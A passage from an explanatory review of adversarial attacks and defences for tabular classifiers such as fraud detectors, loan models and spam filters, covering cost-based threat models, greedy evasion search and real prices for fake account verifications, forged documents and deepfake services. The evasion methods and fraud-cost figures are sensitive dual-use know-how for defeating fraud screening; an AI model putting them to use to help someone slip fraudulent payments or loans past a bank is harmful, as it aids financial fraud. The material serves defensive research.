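Like Chen's method, TREANT chooses thresholds based on the worst an attacker could do. It also checks that later branches of the tree don't give the attacker a better attack than the one already accounted for. In a toy example, the first robust split has a loss of 3.7 under attack. Adding another branch without this check raises the loss to 3.75, but with the check, the loss falls to 3.

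Calzavara and colleagues compared TREANT with two earlier defences. Adversarial boosting adds altered records to the training data, while the robust trees method accounts for only four of the attacker's possible responses to each split. The table shows each model's ROC AUC under attack, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive record above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

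| Data | Attacker's budget | Adversarial boosting | Robust trees | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 30 | 0.902 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Census | 120 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 20 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| Wine quality | 120 | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit card defaults | 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| Credit card defaults | 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

TREANT has little or no advantage against the weakest attackers but a large one against the strongest. Its performance also changed little when the attacker's budget differed from the one used in training, which is useful because a bank can only guess the attacker's actual budget.

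These results show that TREANT is a better way to train against a given set of rules. Every model in the comparison faced the same rules, so the results can't tell us whether those rules describe real attackers better than a norm does.

Chen and colleagues say that their intervals can express the same attackers as these rules and are much faster to use in training, because the computer doesn't have to work through combinations of rules. But they tested only intervals without a shared budget and left adding one to future work.

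### Features computed from other features

Attackers often can't directly edit the features that a model uses. For example, a fraud detector may use the number of payments a card has made in the last 24 hours, which a fraudster can change only by changing the payments themselves.

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, by Melo, Bravo and colleagues, comes from Feedzai, a company that makes fraud detection software, and first appeared at a workshop on machine learning in finance in August 2023. Its attack edits the raw payment, and the system then updates every feature that depends on it. For example, if payments on a card total $1,200 over the last hour, including the current payment of $100, cutting the current payment to $50 lowers the total to $1,150.

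If researchers instead assign a cost to changing each model feature, they can underestimate how hard an attack is. For example, an attack might raise the number of recent payments from 5 to 12 while leaving the total spent unchanged. To do this, the fraudster would have to move or add seven payments, which would change other features.

Assigning a separate cost to each feature can also make an attack look too hard. A fraudster who switches to another stolen card resets every feature that tracks the card's history, so the count of recent payments goes back to 1. That is one action, but $L_0$ counts every feature it changes, and separate feature costs would add up in the same way. A mask is even worse. If researchers mark the payment count as immutable because nobody can edit it directly, their attack can never switch cards.

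Melo and colleagues therefore put the prices on actions. After interviewing experts, they set these costs on a scale where doing everything costs 100:

| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Change network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Change the apparent location | 4 |
| Shift the payment by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Change the amount | up to 26 |
| Use a new card with otherwise similar details | 33 |
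| Use a completely different card | 49 |

They call the values illustrative.

Some consequences of an edit are hard to calculate. For example, moving a payment to another time changes which payments fall in the previous 24 hours. For merchants with many payments, Melo and colleagues looked up the average value at the new time. For small groups, they trained other models to predict the new values and dropped the features that these models predicted badly. The original fraud detector worked about as well without those features.

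The test used about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2 percent were fraudulent. Before any attack, the detector caught 58 percent of the fraud while flagging 1 percent of legitimate payments. Even randomly chosen edits fooled it between 20 and 80 percent of the time, depending on how much the attacker could spend. Changing the card was especially effective.

Melo and colleagues then trained the detector on altered payments. They measured performance only at thresholds where the detector flags at most 1 percent of legitimate payments, since a bank can't investigate many more alerts than that. The training prevented performance losses of about 30 percent under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the original detector did no better than guessing. The detectors trained on altered payments did 4 to 7 percent worse than the original on unaltered payments, and the drop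 was largest for those trained against the most aggressive attacks.

As in the Twitter study, training against a more powerful attacker wasn't always better. A detector trained against attacks costing at most 30, which rules out changing cards, resisted small attacks better than detectors trained against more expensive ones. A bank choosing between them would need to know how easily fraudsters can get another card.

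## How is the cost of a change put into money?

Melo and colleagues gave a new IP address a cost of 3 and a completely different card a cost of 49. Those numbers show which action is harder, but not whether either is worth taking. If the costs are in dollars, a bank can compare them with the size of a fraudulent payment or loan.

### Costs before norms

Researchers were measuring attacks by their cost nine years before Szegedy's team introduced the term "adversarial examples". Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ costs the adversary $W_i(x_i, x_i')$, and changing a whole record costs the sum:

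$$W(x, x') = \sum_i W_i(x_i, x_i').$$

These costs can take almost any form. The main restriction is that changing a value directly never costs more than changing it in two steps, since the adversary could always take the two steps.

The filter scores each word in a message, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain from getting the message through.

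The cheapest set depends on how the costs work. Suppose a message is 2 points over the threshold, and a spammer can add any of three words that are common in legitimate mail:

| Word | Points it removes | Cost at 1 per word | Cost at 0.1 per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| linguistics | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| syntax | 1.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| verb | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |

If each added word costs 1, the spammer should add "linguistics" alone. If each added letter costs 0.1, adding "syntax" and "verb" together costs 1.0, slightly less than the 1.1 for "linguistics". With thousands of words, finding the exact best combination can take far too long, so Dalvi and colleagues round the scores to make the search manageable.

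They tested both kinds of cost on 2,893 emails from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The spammer gained 20 from each message that got through, enough to pay for about 20 extra words or 200 extra characters. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack, and all 481 once the spammer added words. A filter that anticipated the attack missed 93, but it knew the spammer's costs and gains exactly, which Dalvi and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice.

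The spammer in this game also knows exactly how the filter works. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered that unrealistic, and studied an attacker who has to learn about the filter by sending it test messages. They measure cost from $x^a$, the message that the spammer would most like to send:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|.$$

Here $a_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$ by one unit. The cost is an $L_1$ norm weighted by these prices, so an increase still costs the same as an equal decrease. Lowd and Meek use the filter's minimal adversarial cost, which is the lowest cost of any message it accepts, to judge attacks.

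When a model is linear and its features are continuous, the cheapest attack changes only the feature that moves the score most per unit of cost. In the linear model from the discussion of LowProFool, the score rises by 0.30 for every $20,000 of income and by 0.05 for every three hours the applicant delays applying, and she is 0.15 short of approval. Suppose a dollar of false income costs her $1 and an hour's delay costs her 10 cents. Closing the gap with income alone would cost $10,000, but applying nine hours later would cost 90 cents. Under both of the norms compared earlier, she changed both her income and the hour she applied.

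This approach mostly disappeared after adversarial examples appeared in computer vision. As Kireev and colleagues point out, researchers largely replaced costs with $L_p$ norms and other mathematical distances. That made some sense for images, because pixels have no price and someone who can edit one pixel can usually edit them all for free. Security researchers did not drop costs entirely. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), for example, criticise earlier defences for restricting the form of the evasion cost.

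### A price for each feature

Kireev and colleagues brought costs back for tables. Their cost function $c(x, x')$ takes an original record and a changed one, and returns zero if they are identical and a positive number otherwise. In their experiments they add up a separate price for each feature, as Dalvi and colleagues did:

$$c(x, x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x_i').$$

Changes to categories can have prices, just like changes to numbers, and increasing a number can cost more than decreasing it. Since every price is in dollars, the bank can add them up without deciding how many hours are equivalent to a given amount of income.

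They set prices for three datasets:

| Data | What the attacker changes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Type of device | $0.10 |
| | Email domain | $0.20 |
| | Type of payment card | $20 |
| Twitter accounts | Likes or retweets per tweet | $0.025 |
| | Tweets or replies by the account | $2 |
| Home loans | Hour or weekday of the application | $0.10 |
| | Income | $1 per $1 |
| | Phone details | $10 |
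| | Car ownership, housing, occupation | $100 |
| | Education, family status, children | $1,000 |

At the home-loan prices, the three changes to the invented loan application cost:

| Change | Price | What the applicant pays for |
|---|---|---|
| A: income +$10,000 | $10,000 | $1 for each extra dollar |
| B: hour +5 | $0.10 | Applying at a different time |
| C: education swap | $1,000 | A forged diploma, for example |

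The three changes together cost $11,000.10. In dollars, change A is 100,000 times as large as change B, whereas min-max scaling made B about eleven times as large as A.

A budget in dollars can still be misleading. Kireev and colleagues attacked the payment models with budgets of $1, $3, $10 and $30. Changing both the device and the email domain costs 30 cents, and the only other purchase available is a $20 card. The $1, $3 and $10 budgets therefore allow the same attacks.

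Training a model to resist these attacks requires a simplified cost function, because searching for real attacks on every training record would take too long. The simplified cost must never exceed the real one, so the function assigns every swap in a categorical column the cost of the cheapest swap available. If an applicant could leave out her degree for 10 cents but had to pay $1,000 to invent one, both changes would cost 10 cents in training. The function also allows fractional changes of category, so an attacker with $10 can make half of a $20 change of card.

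### A score that gets harder to raise

The home-loan data also contain scores from outside credit agencies. An applicant can't edit these, but she may be able to raise one by credit piggybacking, in which she pays someone with a good credit history to share a line of credit with her. Kireev and colleagues assume that this person has a perfect score of 1 and that each deal moves the applicant's score $x$ to the average of their scores, $(x+1)/2$.

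Each deal therefore halves the distance between her score and 1. After $n$ deals that distance is $(1-x)/2^n$, so the number of deals she needs to reach a score of $x'$ is

$$n = \log_2 \frac{1-x}{1-x'}.$$

If each deal costs $C$, the total cost is

$$c(x, x') = C \log_2 \frac{1-x}{1-x'}.$$

With their price of $10,000 per deal, some examples are:

| Score before | Score after | Increase | Deals | Cost |
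|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.32 | $23,200 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 5.64 | $56,400 |

The first increase is five times as large as the second when measured by a norm, but the two cost the same. Nobody can buy a perfect score, because the cost grows without limit as the score approaches 1.

Applicants can't buy 0.32 of a deal, so raising a score from 0.5 to at least 0.9 would take three deals, which would cost $30,000 and bring the score to about 0.94. The training version of the formula also assigns the same cost to lowering a score as to raising it, although anyone can lower their own score by missing payments. This probably does little harm, since loan applicants rarely want a worse score. Kireev and colleagues say the model isn't fully realistic, because they don't know how the agencies calculate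 their scores. They use it mainly to show that their method can handle costs that don't rise in a straight line.

### Where the prices come from

Only some of the prices come from a market:

| Price | Basis |
|---|---|
| Twitter features, $0.025 to $2 | Estimated cost of buying accounts on darknet markets |
| New payment card, $20 | Darknet markets |
| SIM card, $10 | Darknet markets |
| Device and email domain, $0.10 and $0.20 | Assumption that both take little effort |
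| Income, $1 per $1 | Chosen to show that the method can handle numeric features |
| Official records changed temporarily, $100 | Assumption |
| Forged documents or permanent changes, $1,000 | "For the sake of an example" |
| One piggybacking deal, $10,000 | "For the sake of an example" |

The three market prices are hard to check because Kireev and colleagues don't name the markets or say how many listings they looked at. For the loan data, the two largest fixed prices are made up. Under the method, these are the changes an attacker can least afford, so a bank that used the list would be relying on made-up prices to decide what an attacker can't do.

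### What false income costs

Kireev and colleagues assume that an attacker has to pay $1 for every $1 she adds to her income. This doesn't fit any of the three ways a lender might find out her income. If the lender takes her word for it, change A costs almost nothing. If the lender asks for a payslip, a forged one costs something, but one showing an extra $10,000 shouldn't cost ten times as much as one showing an extra $1,000. If the lender gets the figure from the tax office, she has to earn the extra $10,000, but she keeps it, so it isn't a cost.

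A case at the State Bank of India fits the flat price for forgery. According to Mint's *SBI hit by ₹5.5 crore personal loan scam*, 29 people used forged documents such as salary slips to borrow a total of 55 million rupees from two branches. Seventeen of them were real government employees who had overstated their salaries. Banks there typically lend up to 20 times a borrower's monthly salary, so every extra rupee on the slip could add 20 rupees to the loan. But two branch managers allegedly took part, so the case doesn't show what it costs to get a false salary slip past an honest official. The applicants apparently had to share some of the money with managers and middlemen, another expense missing from the price list.

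Some applicants may now be able to make the payslips themselves. In a survey of 1,018 Australian borrowers, 18 percent said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a mortgage application, and 6 percent had used it for payslips or other proof of income, according to Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents*. The survey doesn't fully support that headline, because it didn't separate people who forged documents from people who used AI to prepare truthful ones. Karin Verspoor, a computing dean at RMIT University, told the magazine that making a realistic forgery used to require specialist software or design skills. If that's no longer true, change A at a lender that accepts emailed payslips may take only a few minutes of the applicant's time, plus the risk of whatever she'd lose if caught.

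### What fake accounts cost

The best price data are for fake online accounts. Many platforms text a code to each new user's phone, and sellers with thousands of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. A team at the University of Cambridge tracks these fees every day for more than 500 platforms, and analysed a year of them in *Science* under the title *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for July 2024 to July 2025:

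| Country | Price of one verification | Platform | Price of one verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

The same service costs about 60 times as much in Japan as in Russia, partly because SIM cards cost more in Japan and buyers have to show photo ID. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* puts the typical price at around 50 cents, while The Jerusalem Post reported that most numbers cost less than 30 cents.

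These figures support some of Kireev's prices better than others. The 20 cents for a new email domain is close to the American price of a verification, which an email provider may require before it opens an account, but it is only about 4 percent of the Japanese price. The $10 for a SIM card is far too high if the lender only texts a code, because renting an American number for one text costs about 26 cents. It may be reasonable if the lender will phone the applicant a month later, because she will need a number she still controls.

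Cheap verifications often fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large provider and more than 90 percent of the time with another. If both charged 26 cents for every attempt, whether or not it worked, a working account would cost an average of $1.24 from the first provider and less than 29 cents from the second. A failed attempt can also lead the platform to ban the buyer's internet address.

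Prices also change with events. In the month before a national election, the price of a verification rose an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp, probably because demand went up. Laws can affect supply too. After Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers stopped offering Russian verifications in September 2025.

The index can also help check the Twitter prices. Its methodology page cites an earlier study in which €10 bought 10,000 likes, or about a tenth of a cent each. Kireev and colleagues price a change in an account's likes per tweet at $0.025, but don't say how big a change that buys. If it buys one more like per tweet, the true cost depends on how many tweets the account has. The extra likes would cost about one cent for an account with 10 tweets and about a dollar for one with 1,000. The price of $0.025 is about right only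 for an account with around 25 tweets.

### What forged documents cost

The price of a forged identity document depends heavily on whether the buyer needs a picture or a physical card. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* describes OnlyFake, a website that advertised images of fake identity cards for $15. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports that Group-IB, which sells fraud protection, found that a ready-made false identity costs up to $15 and a deepfake image service costs $10 to $50.

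Physical documents cost more. A California man sold counterfeit state identity cards to food delivery workers for $250, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). In Russian court cases from 2019 to 2025, forged driving licences cost 30,000 to 80,000 roubles (about $375 to $1,000 at 80 roubles to the dollar), according to a study summarised in the Komsomolskaya Pravda report *Мошенники по поддельным документам повесили на случайных людей сразу четыре ипотеки*.

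None of these prices is for a diploma, so we can't determine the cost of change C from them. But $1,000 is at the top of the range for physical documents and more than 60 times the price of an image. If the bank accepts a photo of a diploma, $1,000 is probably much too high.

Advertised prices may not be what buyers pay. OnlyFake's creator admitted selling more than 10,000 images and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. At $15 each, he would have needed to sell 80,000 images to make that much, so either he sold far more than 10,000 or many customers paid more than $15. Biometric Update reported that the site discounted packages of hundreds or thousands of documents, so bulk buyers may have paid less.

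The document can also be a small part of the total cost. In March 2024, a group of fraudsters used an altered passport to withdraw more than 27 million roubles from someone else's account at a Moscow bank. The man who posed as the owner at the counter received 4.5 million of it. His share was more than 50 times the price of the most expensive driving licence in the Russian study, presumably because he was the one the bank's cameras would record.

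### One purchase, many attacks

Kireev's cost function looks at one pair of records at a time, so it can't take into account that an attacker may already own what the attack requires. If equipment costs $F$ and each attack then costs $v$ to carry out, the average cost of $n$ attacks is

$$\frac{F}{n} + v.$$

Group-IB found companies renting face-swapping software to criminals for $1,000 to $10,000. It also counted 8,065 attempts to fool one financial institution's face checks with deepfakes during loan applications between January and August 2025. If a single group had made all of them with rented software, the rent would come to between 12 cents and $1.24 per attempt. Someone who wanted only one fraudulent loan would have to pay the whole rent or hire a deepfake service for $10 to $50.

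Forged documents can also be reused. Rediff's *How Gurugram Brothers Used AI To Scam Rs 1 Crore In Loans* (2026) reports that police in Delhi accuse two brothers of using AI tools to alter other people's identity documents and taking out more than 70 online loans with them. More than 30 of the loans allegedly used one victim's details. Even if the brothers had paid $15 for that victim's altered document, it would have cost them less than 50 cents per loan.

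Savings like these also occur within a single record. Six columns in the home-loan data show whether the applicant's registered, home and work addresses are in different regions or cities. Kireev and colleagues assign a cost of $100 to changing each one. But an applicant who changes her registered address might alter four of the columns at once, for a total of $400 on their price list. The six columns clearly depend on each other, although Kireev and colleagues say they avoided such features. If all three addresses are in the same city, for instance, none of the region columns can show a difference.

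Melo and colleagues priced actions instead of columns. This solves the problem for the addresses but not for the software, because the cost of the next attack still depends on how many the attacker has already made.

### The cost of searching

An attacker also has to discover which change will work. None of these cost functions charges for that, although Lowd and Meek at least counted the test messages. They trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and charged the spammer 1 for every word added or disguised. Their attack starts from a legitimate email that gets through and turns it step by step into the spam message, keeping only the changes that the filter still accepts. The median results were:

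| Filter | Words the spammer can use | Words changed | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 10,000 |

The longer word list saved the spammer 11 words against the naive Bayes filter but required 236,000 more test messages, or about 21,000 for each word saved. That is worth doing only if test messages are practically free, as they may be for a spammer with his own account behind the filter. Lowd and Meek note that in some settings any test would be too expensive.

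Bank fraud is probably one of those settings. Attacks like Kireev's can take thousands of queries, and the attacker sees the model's exact score after each one. A real fraudster usually learns only whether a payment went through. If every refusal also made a $20 card useless, 1,000 tests would cost up to $20,000, far more than the 30 cents that the change itself costs. The fraudster might still recover the money by using the same trick on many later payments, so the cost of searching can also be spread over many attacks.

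### Is a lower bound enough?

Kireev and colleagues accept that a bank can't know an attacker's exact costs. They argue that it only needs a lower bound, meaning prices that are no higher than the real ones. Let $\underline{c}$ be the bank's estimate and $c$ the real cost. If $\underline{c}(x, x') \leq c(x, x')$ for every possible change, then

$$\{x' : c(x, x') \leq \varepsilon\} \subseteq \{x' : \underline{c}(x, x') \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

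Any record that the attacker can afford at the real prices is also affordable at the estimated ones. A model that withstands every change affordable at the estimated prices therefore also withstands every change affordable at the real prices.

This argument is valid, so many of the omissions above do not harm security. Leaving out accomplices, failed verifications and test payments makes the estimated cost too low, so the bank prepares for a stronger attacker than it will face.

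Other mistakes make the estimate too high. At $1 per dollar of income, a bank that trains its model against a budget of $1,000 assumes that nobody can overstate their income by more than $1,000. If the bank doesn't check incomes, our applicant can make change A for nothing, and the model hasn't been trained against it. Adding up the prices of changes to each column can also overstate the cost, even if each price is correct, because one new address can change several columns. The Cambridge figures can also be too high, because they are averages weighted by how many verifications each seller has in stock, while an attacker can go to the cheapest seller that works.

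A bound that holds today may also stop holding if prices fall. No index like the one for fake accounts seems to exist for forged documents, so most of the evidence comes from people in the fraud-prevention industry. In *Low-cost AI models are fuelling India's growing deepfake fraud threat* (Kawale, 2026), executives at two Indian fraud-prevention companies say that fraudsters can run deepfake models on a gaming computer and need much less expertise than they used to. Both companies sell defences, so they have a reason to emphasise the threat, but the $15 identity cards suggest they are right about the cost.

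A fall in prices has the same effect as a larger budget, since $10 buys twice as much if every price halves. The effect can also be sudden. A fraudster with a budget of $10 can't buy a new card for $20, but if the price drops to $9, they can change the card as well as the device and the email domain.

If a bank set its prices close to zero to be safe, the model would have to withstand almost any change to the features that an attacker can reach, and the simplest way to do that is to ignore those features. On the home-loan data, this cuts accuracy from 68.0 to 55.6 percent, when guessing gets 50.1 percent. A lower bound is useful only if it is fairly close to the real price, so the bank still needs to know roughly what that price is. Kireev and colleagues nearly concede this at the end of their paper, where they say the defender must estimate the attacker's costs and budget, and call this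 a strong assumption.

In some cases a bank can raise the cost of a change instead of estimating it. OurTop10, the company behind the Australian survey, wants lenders to be able to check a borrower's declared income against tax records, with the borrower's consent. An applicant would then gain nothing from a forged payslip, however cheap it was. Checks also cost the bank money, and Mint's *Code wars* reports that verification is getting more expensive wherever companies rely on documents or photographs as proof.

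## What happens when attacks and defences are judged by profit?

Cost alone doesn't show whether an attack is worth making. A fraudster who spends $20 to get a $15 payment accepted loses money, but one who spends $20 to get a $2,000 payment accepted makes a large profit. Kireev and colleagues therefore also measure the attacker's gain, and judge attacks and defences by gain minus cost.

### Gain, utility and two attackers

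The gain $g(x)$ is what the attacker receives if the classifier accepts the record. For card payments, it is the amount of the payment. Utility is the gain minus the cost of turning the original record $x$ into the changed record $x^*$:

$$u(x^*) = g(x^*) - c(x, x^*).$$

A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ for every record and uses any successful change within that budget. A utility-bounded attacker goes ahead only if $u(x^*) \geq \tau$, where the margin $\tau$ is the smallest profit that makes the attack worthwhile.

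Suppose a fraudster can get a blocked payment through by changing the type of card ($20) and the email domain ($0.20). On a payment of $267, the utility is $246.80. On a payment of $15, the fraudster loses $5.20. A cost-bounded attacker with $30 to spend on each record attacks both payments, while a utility-bounded attacker attacks only the $267 payment.

In a conference talk, Kireev and colleagues used the same $267 payment with different prices: $20 for the card, $0.50 for the email and $14 for a new billing country. That leaves the attacker $232.50, so the exact prices hardly matter for a payment of this size.

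If the changes don't affect the gain, the utility rule can be rearranged:

$$g(x) - c(x, x^*) \geq \tau \iff c(x, x^*) \leq g(x) - \tau = \varepsilon(x).$$

The utility-bounded attacker is then a cost-bounded attacker with a separate budget for each record:

| Payment | Fixed budget of $30 | Budget with $\tau = \$0$ | Budget with $\tau = \$50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $30 | $15 | none |
| $60 | $30 | $60 | $10 |
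| $267 | $30 | $267 | $217 |
| $2,000 | $30 | $2,000 | $1,950 |

Many of these budgets allow the same changes, because changing all three available features (device, email domain and card type) costs only $20.30. With a margin of $50, an attacker can afford every change on a payment of at least $70.30 and none on a payment below $50.10. On this dataset, the margin therefore mostly sets the minimum payment size at which an attacker can afford changes.

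### Searching for the cheapest change

To find attacks, Kireev and colleagues treat every possible version of a record as a point on a map. A link joins two versions if they differ in one feature, and the length of the link is the price of that change. The search works as follows:

1. Start at the original record.
2. List every affordable version that differs from the current one in a single feature.
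3. For each version, divide the shift in the classifier's score towards the desired answer by the price of the change.
4. Move to the version with the largest shift per dollar.
5. Repeat until the classifier gives the desired answer or the attacker can't afford another change.

Suppose a payment's fraud score has to fall by 0.06. Changing the device lowers it by 0.02 for $0.10, changing the email lowers it by 0.05 for $0.20, and changing the card lowers it by 0.30 for $20. The reductions per dollar are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.015, so the search changes the email first and then the device. If the effects are additive, the payment gets through for $0.30, whereas an attacker who looked only for the largest reduction would have paid $20 to change the card.

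Because the search needs only the model's scores, it works on decision trees as well as neural networks. But it is greedy, meaning it takes the best next step without looking further ahead, so the change it finds can cost more than necessary. Kireev and colleagues measured the extra cost by comparing it with an exhaustive search that always finds the cheapest successful change. Against TabNet, a neural network for tables, the greedy search's changes cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Over all models, the average was 1.80 times and the median was 1, so at least half of the attacks cost as little as possible.

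A few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum. On the payment data, this can happen only if the search chose a $20 card when a change costing 20 cents or less would have worked. Features can interact, so after the best first step, sometimes only an expensive change succeeds.

Widening the search to keep the best 100 candidates at each step instead of one left the success rate at 45.3 percent with a $10 budget, but reduced the number of successes per unit of time by more than 80 percent. A gradient attack that used prices as weights, broadly similar to Ballet's, succeeded less often against TabNet and cost more, even with 1,000 steps.

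### Attacks on undefended models

Averaged over the three kinds of model, the greedy search fooled the payment detectors on 45.3 percent of the records they had classified correctly with a budget of $10, and 56.6 percent with $30. Since $10 can't buy a new card, an attacker can get four-fifths of the benefit for 30 cents. (The paper also gives 68.2 percent for an unlimited budget. This is hard to explain, because $30 already pays for every possible change. For the wider searches, the figures for $30 and an unlimited budget are identical, as they should be.)

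The average profit from a successful attack on the payment data ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. TabNet was the most profitable target, and the attack could succeed on nearly every test record. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was only 62 percent accurate even before the attack. On the home-loan data, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000.

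These averages include only successful attacks, so they don't measure total losses. An attacker who demands at least $500 per payment will have an average profit of at least $500 even if only three payments qualify. To estimate its losses, a bank has to multiply the average profit by the number of successful attacks.

### Training against a money budget

The obvious defence is adversarial training, but the greedy search is too slow for it. According to the talk by Kireev and colleagues, each attack takes 1 to 10 seconds. At one second per record, attacking 100,000 records would take more than a day, and training the payment models took 400 passes over their data.

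Kireev and colleagues therefore replace the search with a gradient attack on the simplified, never-too-high costs described earlier. After one-hot encoding, the attacker can choose any perturbation $\delta$ that satisfies

$$\sum_j w_j\,|\delta_j| \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $w_j$ is the price of changing entry $j$ by one unit. Geometrically, the allowed perturbations form a weighted $L_1$ ball, which extends further in the directions where changes are cheap. For a category, $w_j$ is half the price of the cheapest swap, because a swap changes two entries. For a number, $w_j$ can differ between increases and decreases.

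For each training record, the attack takes 20 gradient steps and after each step returns to the nearest point within the budget. The model then learns from the altered record. With a $1,000 budget at the home-loan prices, the altered application might have $1,000 of extra income or a different education category.

To defend against a utility-bounded attacker, the method gives each record its own budget, $\varepsilon(x) = \max(g(x) - \tau,\ 0)$. With a margin $\tau$ of $50, training leaves a $15 payment unaltered and allows up to $217 of changes to a $267 payment. The model can therefore keep using a feature that attackers could change when a payment is too small to be worth stealing.

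The simpler defence mentioned earlier is to drop every feature that the attacker can change, at some cost in accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered records was:

| Data | Undefended model | Changeable features dropped | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |

Adversarial training is worth using only if the resulting model is more accurate than the one in the middle column and harder to fool than the undefended one. On the Twitter data, dropping the features lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, so Kireev and colleagues didn't test any other defence there.

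On the other two datasets, attackers made a substantial profit against a model trained for a fixed budget only when they spent more than that budget. But on the payment data, a model trained against a budget of $30 lost so much accuracy that dropping the three features was better. That makes sense, because $30 buys every possible change, and a model that resists them all can hardly use those features.

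Training against a profit margin also worked on payments, where attackers succeeded only if they accepted a smaller profit than the defender had assumed. It worked less completely on loans, where models trained with margins below $500,000 still let through some attackers who wanted more than that. With a margin of $1 million, attackers' success rate fell by 40 percent with no loss of accuracy. The lack of any accuracy loss is not very surprising, since training with that margin leaves every application for a smaller loan unaltered.

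### When the defender expects the wrong attacker

A bank rarely knows whether its attackers have a fixed budget or a target profit, so Kireev and colleagues also tested each defence against the other attacker:

| Trained against | Tested against | Card payments | Home loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit margin | Fixed budget | More robust than the undefended model | More robust, even with loose margins |
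| Fixed budget | Profit margin | More robust as the training budget grows | Little improvement |

On the loan data, a model trained against a fixed budget of $4,000 gave the attacker a higher average utility than the undefended model did. Kireev and colleagues conclude that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective should train against a profit margin. Training this way consistently gave better protection against utility-bounded attackers for the same accuracy, while neither defence was better overall against cost-bounded attackers.

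The rise in utility may look worse than it was, because the average again leaves out failed attacks. If attackers can obtain 90 loans of $100,000 and 10 loans of $900,000, and the changes cost nothing, their average profit is $180,000 and their total profit is $18 million. A defence that blocks all the small loans raises the average to $900,000 but cuts the total to $9 million. A fixed training budget could have this kind of effect, since attackers who want larger loans will spend more to get past the defence.

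The loan test also compares budgets of very different sizes. The largest fixed budget listed is $10,000, but with a margin of $300,000, the model trains against someone who will spend up to $700,000 to get a $1 million loan. The second defence may be stronger partly because it assumes much richer attackers, and not only because it varies the budget between records. Separating the two effects would require testing a fixed budget of several hundred thousand dollars. Such a budget would probably reduce accuracy a lot, because the model would prepare for people who spend that much even to get a small loan.

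(Neither the $4,000 budget nor the $1 million margin is in the paper's list of training settings, so it is unclear exactly how the researchers trained those two models.)

### Is the gain realistic?

For home loans, the gain is the whole amount of the loan. This suits a thief who disappears with the money, but most people who exaggerate on a loan application presumably plan to repay it. Suppose our applicant wants to borrow $20,000, and getting the loan from this bank instead of a more expensive lender would save her $2,000. At the home-loan prices, her three changes are worth:

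| Change | Cost | Utility if the gain is the whole loan | Utility if the gain is the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: income +$10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | −$8,000 |
| B: hour +5 | $0.10 | $19,999.90 | $1,999.90 |
| C: education swap | $1,000 | $19,000 | $1,000 |

The profit rule barely restrains the attacker because it counts the whole loan as the gain. The price list covers 25 features besides income and the outside credit scores, and changing all 25 costs $4,340.50. Anyone applying for a larger loan than that could change them all without losing money. The average profits of $400,000 to $600,000 therefore reflect the size of the loans more than the difficulty of the attacks.

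For Twitter accounts, the gain is the number of followers. Subtracting a dollar cost from that number means valuing each follower at $1.

The utility formula also assumes that attackers know whether a change will work before they pay for it. If they don't, they have to multiply the gain by the chance of success. With a 5 percent chance of getting the $267 payment through, a fraudster who spends $20.20 can expect to receive $13.35 on average.

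In the main experiments, attackers can't change the gain. A thief with a stolen card can usually choose how much to spend, as in the paper's own example of a payment raised from $200 to $2,000. In an appendix, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change the amount, but charge $1 for each extra dollar. If the attacker raises the payment by $d$, the utility is

$$(g + d) - (c + d) = g - c,$$

which is the same as before. At this price, a larger payment brings no extra profit, so the attacker has a reason to change the amount only if doing so makes the model more likely to accept the payment. It is no surprise that results against undefended models barely changed. A thief who pays with someone else's money wouldn't face this charge.

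Even so, the defence became less predictable. Every model trained against a profit margin still resisted attacks better than an undefended one, but some trained with loose margins did better than others trained with strict ones. Kireev and colleagues suggest this happened because the training still assumed a constant gain.

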